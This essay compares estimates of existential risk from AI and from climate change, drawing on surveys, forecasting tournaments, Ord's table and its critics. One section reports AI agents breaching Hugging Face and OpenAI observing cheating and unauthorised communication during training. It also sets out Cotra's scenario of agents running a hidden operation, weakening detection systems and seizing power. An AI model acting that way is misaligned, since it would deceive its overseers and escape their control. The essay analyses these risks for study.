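Carlsmith's argument leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. A random half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

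The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would therefore find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, based on the lack of significance alone.

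Other results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much models from late 2026 would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might also benefit more from the same models. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials themselves. A person who managed all of this would still be far from having a pathogen that could kill everyone.

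### Two readings of the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the breach, found it far more severe than she had expected. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the breach with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, and says the breach feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the breach went towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover is, and she gives no probability of extinction.

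Cotra expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will be able to start and sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Newer, more capable models might then join it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed them more and more of its work. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same models, the agents could seize power. Cotra also fears that later agents would hide their activity better, so there might be no second warning as clear as this one. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is similarly alarmed and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

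Others see no way for present AI systems to cause extinction. Business Today reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review finds no realistic path to it based on what AI can do today, while another notes that some developments once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* treats pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation was "still controllable" (*Doomsday tech*, carried by Prothom Alo).

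The sceptics are mostly talking about present systems and Cotra about their successors, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about extinction, told AFP that such fears do not concern current AI and that human misuse is the bigger risk in the next year or two. The two sides disagree mainly over how fast capabilities will grow and whether companies will learn to contain them in time. Cotra can point to how far the agents got in the July breach, while anyone who expects people to have many chances to stop a dangerous system can point out that OpenAI stopped this one.

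Even very strong evidence for Carlsmith's early premises would leave most of the question open. Someone who became certain of the first two, and kept his other figures, would put the risk at about 10%. If they also became certain of the third, on the difficulty of alignment, the figure would rise to about 25%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether misaligned systems would do enormous damage and whether people could recover from it. Nobody has observed either, so estimates of both extrapolate from much weaker systems.

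### Where climate science starts to extrapolate

Climate scientists can support more of their argument with measurements than researchers of AI risk can. Thermometers, satellites and ocean floats record the warming. Attribution studies establish its cause by simulating the climate with and without human emissions and comparing both simulations with the record. In its 2021 report, the IPCC found that the planet had warmed by about 1.06°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The lower atmosphere has also warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter Sun.

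Similar methods can estimate how much warming has changed the odds of a particular heatwave or drought, as in the studies of Syria. Researchers have also measured crop losses and the effects of export bans. They start to extrapolate when they ask how societies would respond to a much hotter world. With AI, they have to extrapolate at an earlier step, when they ask how a more capable system would behave. For both risks, there is little evidence about whether they would lead to war or collapse.

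AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists, who have only one Earth to study, because a company can retrain a model with one thing changed or run it thousands of times. OpenAI, for example, found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach. Outsiders can seldom do such work because the companies hold the models and the records. METR wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. No single company or government controls the evidence on climate change, because many countries run their own weather stations and satellites.

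The survey by Bengio and colleagues, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, is the closest thing to an IPCC report for AI.

| | International AI Safety Report (2026) | IPCC report on the physical science (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A team of more than 30 writers, led by one chair | 234 authors from more than 60 countries |
| Role of governments | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback | Governments approved the summary line by line |
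| Evidence | Research published before December 2025, on risks from the most advanced AI | More than 14,000 works on the whole physical climate system |
| Uncertainty | Ordinary words such as "some experts" and "plausible" | Fixed scales that tie words such as "likely" to probabilities |

Governments approve the IPCC's summary, which makes it slow to write but hard for them to disown. The AI report depends more on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and has warned about extinction. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about such warnings. Kasirzadeh was one of its writers.

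Climate and AI risks are worded differently because the evidence for them differs. The IPCC can attach a probability to a range of warming because many independent measurements and models bear on it. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. They give no probability of their own, and the IPCC gives none for human extinction, so its scales can't be used to compare the two extinction risks.

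Findings about AI also go out of date much faster than findings about climate change. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, and that they lost track of their progress on longer tasks. Five months after publication, hundreds of OpenAI's agents passed work to one another to keep joint projects going for days. By contrast, the IPCC called it "extremely likely" in 2013 that people had caused most of the recent warming, and eight years later it called the human influence "unequivocal".

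## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The official reports give no probability of human extinction, so other researchers have tried to get one by surveying specialists in a hazard or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Surveys have put such questions to AI researchers since 2016, but hardly ever to climate scientists. This gap limits the comparison more than the wide disagreement about AI does.

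### What AI researchers answer

Most of the survey figures in circulation come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the third, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is broadly an existential catastrophe, but the question had no deadline and covered misuse as well as misaligned systems.

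The researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to this question ran from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked about a narrower event, in which extinction or disempowerment results from people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The median was 10%, higher than for the broader event, even though the broader event includes the narrower one and so must be at least as probable. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

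AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the breach of Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

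The median exaggerates the change because people favour round numbers. Few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of the respondents give 10% or more. In the fourth survey, 51% did, with three versions of the question combined.

Researchers who see a serious risk do not necessarily want AI to slow down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. More of them worried about nearer problems. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information with AI's help deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could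 answer in their own words. A researcher can think the existential risk is serious without naming it as their main concern, since a one-in-ten chance of a distant disaster may trouble them less than something they see every day.

### Estimates from individuals

Some of the figures that newspapers quote are one person's opinion. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that in September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger works on aligning AI systems with human values, so he knows the subject well, but he did not publish a calculation that others could check.

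The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the estimate correctly in its body. The summary at the top, however, attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to one researcher, and shortens the period from ten years to "this decade", or about four years.

Hinton told the BBC in the same week that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

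Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

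Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models probably learned from the same published surveys and debates and so did not form their estimates independently.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in particular hazards. About half of the 169 participants came from each group. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. They worked first alone, then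 in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for long-range questions the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted others' answers. This rewards careful thought about what informed people believe, even though they may all be wrong.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of every human. The medians for 2100 were as follows.

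| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens to end humanity. Their estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of about eight, and months of discussion did little to reduce the difference.

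The table has no row for climate change because the organisers did not offer it as a separate cause of extinction. Their questions about climate change covered topics such as future temperatures, renewable energy and carbon capture. Participants could include deaths from warming in their estimates of extinction from any cause, so one might try to estimate the climate risk by subtracting the other rows from the total.

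The median risks for separate causes do not necessarily add up to the median for all causes. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 1%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war, and the third to warming. The median for each cause is zero, but the median for all causes is 1%, and the difference cannot be attributed to any particular hazard.

### The expert panel of 2026

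The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panel members answered for two possible futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

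| Median AI expert's chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the rapid future, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, from any cause, at 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median ratio was 67% in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one.

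The remainder includes climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. The institute did not separate these, but the answers for the rapid future still allow a limited comparison. If AI accounts for two-thirds of an expert's total, climate change can account for at most one-third, unless the expert counts the same event under both. At least half of the experts must therefore think that AI would be more likely than climate change to cause such a catastrophe in the rapid future. The answers for the slow future don't show which they would rank higher.

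The five-year window makes this result more likely. Suppose that failed harvests and heat killed 2 billion people over 50 years. That would average 200 million deaths every five years, or 2.5% of today's population. Adding the roughly 300 million people who die in five years anyway brings the total to only about 6%. This disaster would not count, whereas a pandemic that killed half as many people in two years would. In addition, the panellists know AI well but may have no special knowledge of food supplies or climate.

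Estimates of AI risk are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a similarly low threshold, counting more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss as catastrophic. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is 800 million deaths, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The paper reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which researchers collect and combine judgements over several rounds. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*,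 recommend this technique because it brings different viewpoints together and lets people answer anonymously. However, it cannot make a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss comparable with a 10% chance of extinction.

### The missing survey of climate scientists

There appears to be no published survey of climate scientists on how likely warming is to end humanity. Journalists have asked them how much warming they expect. In a 2021 Nature survey, about six in ten of the 92 IPCC authors who responded expected at least 3°C by 2100. In a 2024 Guardian survey of 380 IPCC authors and editors, 77% expected at least 2.5°C. Most of the Nature respondents also expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes, but "catastrophic" can mean anything from a flooded city to the end of civilisation.

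A survey of extinction risk left out climate change as early as 2008, when the organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from several causes. The list included superintelligent AI, war, pandemics and nanotechnology. The median estimate for superintelligent AI was 5%.

Researchers could fill this gap by convening a panel, like the one Mach and colleagues convened on civil war, to work through the steps from warming to famine, war and failed recovery. It would need more than climate scientists, because understanding how clouds respond to heat is not enough to judge whether survivors could rebuild. The same problem weakens the AI surveys. Someone who designs neural networks may have a good idea of what future systems could do, but no special insight into how governments would respond.

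Metaculus, a public forecasting website, comes closer to putting both hazards on one scale. In a series that began in 2018, it asks whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100. Further questions ask whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will come from AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology, or climate change and geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. Others ask whether it will kill at least 95% of humanity. Forecasters' answers can then be multiplied:

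P(near-extinction through climate) = P(catastrophe) × P(climate is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die, given a climate catastrophe)

Hypothetical values of 20%, 10% and 5%, for example, multiply to 0.1%. Using the answers for AI instead of those for climate gives a figure for the same outcome and period, which the surveys of researchers cannot provide.

The method has weaknesses too. The climate category covers both warming and failed attempts to cool the planet, and a war that began with a failed harvest would have to be counted under a single cause. The five-year window again excludes slow disasters. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict near-extinction accurately, because they would be unlikely to benefit from their points if it happened.

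### Why informed people disagree about AI

Ignorance of the arguments explains some of the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students and found that their beliefs tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool usually thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

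The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, but 63% of the whole sample had never heard of it or knew little beyond the name. Some researchers may therefore dismiss the argument for AI risk without knowing one of its main premises.

The causation could also be reversed, since people who consider a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Field also found that the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with some technical concepts in machine learning. The contrast between the professions is based on very few people, because only about a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety. Most of these were recruited through a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. Still, 77% of the participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be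 concerned about catastrophic risks.

Well-informed people also disagree after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at around 0.1%. The participants had read each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain most of the gap. Many sceptics began by assuming that a drastic change in how the world works is improbable and needs strong evidence. The worried participants thought that creating something more capable than humanity was already such a change.

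### Who answers, and in what form

Nine in ten people invited to AI Impacts' fourth survey did not respond. If they were less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), about the third survey, which had a 15% response rate. The reader argued that researchers who think little about the risks may not have opened the invitation.

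The possible error is large. Suppose that 51% of respondents give a 10% or greater chance of disaster, but only 20% of the others would. The share among everyone invited is then:

(0.10 × 51%) + (0.90 × 20%) = 23%

The 20% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in advance, and it defends its methods in its *FAQ*. Its sample may also miss worried people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts got its names.

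Specialists may overrate the hazard they study. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone is more likely to make a career of preventing it, so AI safety researchers would be unusually worried even if their research had taught them nothing. But they may also have good reasons to worry that outsiders haven't considered. Surveying a different profession would not remove bias, because people who build AI for a living, for example, have an incentive to believe that it is safe.

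The form of the answer can matter even more. To test this, the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds, then answered as "1 in" some number. The typical estimate in the second group was several orders of magnitude lower.

Most people seldom use percentages below 1%, so "1%" may be their way of writing "very unlikely". Someone who writes 1 in a million instead has lowered the estimate by a factor of 10,000 without necessarily changing their mind about the danger. The examples may also have pulled answers too far down. The test does not show which format is right, and experts used to probabilities may be less sensitive to the format. But the difference between formats makes the public's figures nearly useless for judging the absolute size of the risk, and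 it means that an AI estimate obtained in one format is not comparable with a climate estimate obtained in another.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can see whether it rained on about ten of them, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. The tournament's organisers instead looked at whether the people who did well on its short-range questions were optimists or pessimists about the long run.

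The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that, by mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. These results therefore give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the specialists' 3%, or the reverse.

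Both groups underestimated some of AI's progress. The median specialist expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the world will change slowly, but that assumption made their forecasts less accurate here, which is a reason to suspect that their estimates of AI's abilities are too low. The error is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, which also depends on whether AI systems are misaligned and whether people can stop them.

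Humanity's survival to 2100 would reveal little about which group had better estimated the risk of extinction through AI. The superforecasters' estimate implied a 99.62% chance of survival, and the specialists' implied 97%. If humanity survives, someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure only from 50% to 50.7%.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

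In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers had estimated existential risks. The methods included individual opinion, surveys, prediction markets, extrapolation from smaller disasters, and diagrams of the failures that would have to combine to cause a catastrophe. Beard and his co-authors judged the methods by their rigour, their treatment of uncertainty, their ease of use for researchers and their usefulness to policymakers. They found that no method was best for every purpose. They criticised researchers more sharply for continuing to cite figures from poor applications of these methods when better ones existed.

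Seth Baum agreed with much of this in a reply published the same year, but pointed out that methods that give better results generally take more work. A survey answer takes a few seconds, while a detailed model of how a disaster might unfold can take years. He also stressed that catastrophes occur at different speeds and may overlap, so analysts cannot simply add up the probabilities of separate events. The same concern applies to the five-year window and single-cause categories in the forecasting questions. Baum argued that many decisions do not require a probability of existential catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decision they want to inform.

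In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction through AI rest only on personal judgement. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer has, and no physical laws to calculate from, as an astronomer has for an asteroid's path. Forecasters with good records on ordinary events may be wrong about very rare ones by a factor of a hundred, and their records would not reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better justification before restricting what people may do. They prefer policies that make society more resilient and are worthwhile whether the risk is large or small.

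Their objection also applies to the last number in a calculation like Halstead's, the chance that extreme warming kills everyone.

A common answer is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose that a precaution costs $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the possible loss is $8,000 trillion, and the precaution is worth its cost when:

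p × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion > $50 billion

This is true if p, the risk without the precaution, exceeds about 1 in 16,000. A government that accepts the other figures but refuses to pay is acting as though the risk were smaller. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a reason not to wait for better evidence: nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the tenth is as hard to justify as p. A badly designed rule might remove none of the risk, or increase it by pushing developers to work in secret. But the calculation helps show which decisions depend on the disputed estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about sixty times the threshold, so both they and the specialists should support this precaution. If it cost $20 trillion, the threshold would be 2.5%, and only the specialists' estimate of 3% would justify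 it. No survey or tournament has given a government good grounds for choosing between the two estimates.

The damage expected at 2 or 3 degrees of warming is enough to justify many cuts in emissions, even if there is no chance of extinction. Some precautions against AI, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, can also be justified without a risk of extinction. A worldwide halt to developing more capable systems would be much harder to justify that way, since it would give up large benefits mainly to avoid a catastrophe whose probability is in dispute.

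## Rankings that put both risks on one scale

Surveys and tournaments have mostly left climate change out of their questions about extinction, so the best-known comparison of the two risks comes from one person, Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Institutions have also published rankings, and at least one places climate change well above AI.

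### Ord's table

| Cause of an existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
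| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the hazards are independent, humanity's chance of escaping them all is the product of its chances of escaping each one. The total risk is then:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) = 0.178, or about 1 in 6

AI accounts for more than half of the total existential risk in Ord's estimate. Climate change adds so little that removing it would not change the rounded total.

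The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, its chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 500 million. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, that chance would be 82%. A high natural risk is therefore hard to believe, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI or for warming as fast as today's.

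Ord's estimate for AI starts from about an even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall view of AI researchers. His 1 in 10 therefore implies a 1 in 5 chance that such machines would cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's original figures imply only 7.9%, assuming the systems are feasible. Ord reasoned that people control the planet because of their mental abilities, and should expect to lose control to something more capable unless they have a very good plan for keeping it. His figure includes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

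It is less clear which other AI disasters Ord included in his 1 in 10 estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, lists five possibilities. AI systems might pursue aims of their own, make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, obey a malicious owner, serve values that people later regret, or destabilise something like nuclear deterrence. Ord mostly discusses the first. If his estimate excludes the others, he must put the total risk from AI higher than the figure in the table.

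For climate change, Ord worked through the three steps Halstead later used, from emissions to warming to damage. Doubling carbon dioxide would alone warm the planet by only about 1.2°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour and changes in clouds add more warming, but how much is hard to estimate. When Ord wrote the book, there seemed to be about a 1 in 6 chance that climate sensitivity, the total eventual warming from a doubling, was above 4.5°C. Ord later explained in *The Precipice Revisited* that much of the existential risk he saw came from that possibility.

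Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as risky. The forum post calls this margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and suggests that some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. If the AI figure were ten times too high and the climate figure ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

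In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he finished the book. Emissions are on a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios he had considered, far below the one behind many of the direst forecasts. He also cited the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity. People reduced the risk from emissions, partly by acting to cut them, while better evidence showed that the risk from high climate sensitivity had always been smaller than Ord feared.

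He found the overall effect of the changes in AI harder to judge. The most advanced systems of 2019 were agents that had learned to win games without learning anything about human values. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so the difficulty is now making them care about it. They were also not agents by default, which Ord found somewhat reassuring. But some of the world's largest companies had begun racing to release AI products, though governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. The reassurance about agents has weakened since he spoke, because developers have turned language models into agents that work for hours without supervision, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

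None of this changed Ord's published estimates, most of which he had rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Nuclear war and climate change therefore both remain at 1 in 1,000, though he thinks the risk from nuclear war has risen and the risk from climate change has fallen. In a later interview with The Generalist, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk at roughly one in six.

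### Disputes over the two figures

Halstead estimates the direct risk from warming at no more than about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Thorstad has drawn on Halstead's work in a series of blog posts about exaggerated risks, starting with Ord's climate estimate. Halstead's and Ord's estimates may differ partly because Ord also counts a collapse without recovery. But if collapse accounts for most of Ord's estimate, he needs evidence that it would be permanent, and the studies of past societies do not provide it.

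Thorstad also considers AI much less dangerous than Carlsmith does. Another critic of Ord's book broke the AI risk into four steps. The critic gave a 50% chance that people build AI able to outperform them at essentially everything within the century. Such an AI would then have to be able to take over, have a reason to do so, and either kill everyone or keep control permanently. The critic called each of these unlikely and gave it 10%:

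0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

This is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. The critic argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation. They rose by taking over existing organisations and winning followers, which a machine without a body might find difficult. An AI system might also settle for a good enough result, as people often do, instead of pursuing one goal without limit. If AI did take control, its aims could later change, so the loss need not be permanent.

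These doubts about each step are reasonable, but they don't lead to 10% in particular. Many people would also call a 30% chance unlikely, and using 30% for each of the last three steps gives a result of 1 in 74. The critic also treated the steps as roughly independent, but if AI can easily take over, people may also find it hard to take back control. On the first step, the critic doubted that existing methods could lead to general AI without substantially new ideas, but the progress of AI agents since then has made that doubt less persuasive.

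Still, the calculation has an advantage over Ord's estimate, because a reader can dispute each number separately. Ord writes that his figures reflect more than the arguments in his chapters, so nobody else can fully reconstruct them.

Lowering only one of the two figures can reverse the ranking. Someone who accepted this critic's number for AI and Ord's for climate change would conclude that climate change is twice as dangerous as AI. If they used Halstead's number for climate change instead, they would conclude that AI is 50 times as dangerous as climate change. A sceptic who doubts Ord's judgement about AI has a similar reason to doubt his judgement about extreme warming, since neither of his estimates comes from a record of past events.

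Other critics think that lists like Ord's understate the risk from climate change. Beard and Kemp complain that instead of asking whether climate change poses an existential risk, authors ask the easier question of whether its direct effects would make the Earth uninhabitable. Kemp (2023), who had already avoided the term "existential risk" in *Climate Endgame*, goes further and says that even the first question is not sensible.

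Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the whole approach behind such lists. The best-known definitions of existential risk, which go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, count a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be a catastrophe in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They want researchers to study what could kill people separately from which futures are worth having.

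Cremer and Kemp's criticism matters for the ranking because the definition determines which harms count. Permanent rule by machines counts in full even if nobody dies, while centuries of hunger in a hotter world do not count if humanity eventually recovers. A different definition could narrow the gap between the two risks, though it would not by itself make climate change more likely to cause extinction. Their objections to arbitrary categories and weak methods also apply to the AI figure.

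One writer on climate risk argues more specifically for a higher figure. On this view, most of the uncertainty is about how much damage a given amount of warming would do, so it is not obviously unreasonable to think climate change is as great an existential risk as AI. Ord's reasons for lowering his estimate concerned only emissions and climate sensitivity, not the damage from warming. But for the risk to reach 1 in 10 when expected warming is below 3 degrees, such warming would need roughly a one in ten chance of causing a collapse without recovery. Nothing in the research on food, conflict or past societies supports a number that high, though the research is too thin to rule it out.

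### Climate change as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord also considers risk factors, which add to existential risk indirectly. He measures a factor by comparing the total existential risk in the world as it is with the total if the factor were at its lowest possible level. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that a tenth of the total would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen in the next century. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is 1.7 percentage points, far more than his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war.

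The same method can be applied to climate change. Suppose that warming raises the total risk of 1 in 6 by a twentieth, through famine, migration and conflict between states. The twentieth is invented, and no study has measured the real value. The addition is:

0.167 × 0.05 = 0.0083, or about 0.8 percentage points

This is eight times Ord's direct figure of 0.1 points. The answer is almost the same if his total already includes the effect of warming, as it should if he was describing the world as it is, because removing the effect would lower the total from 16.7% to 15.9%.

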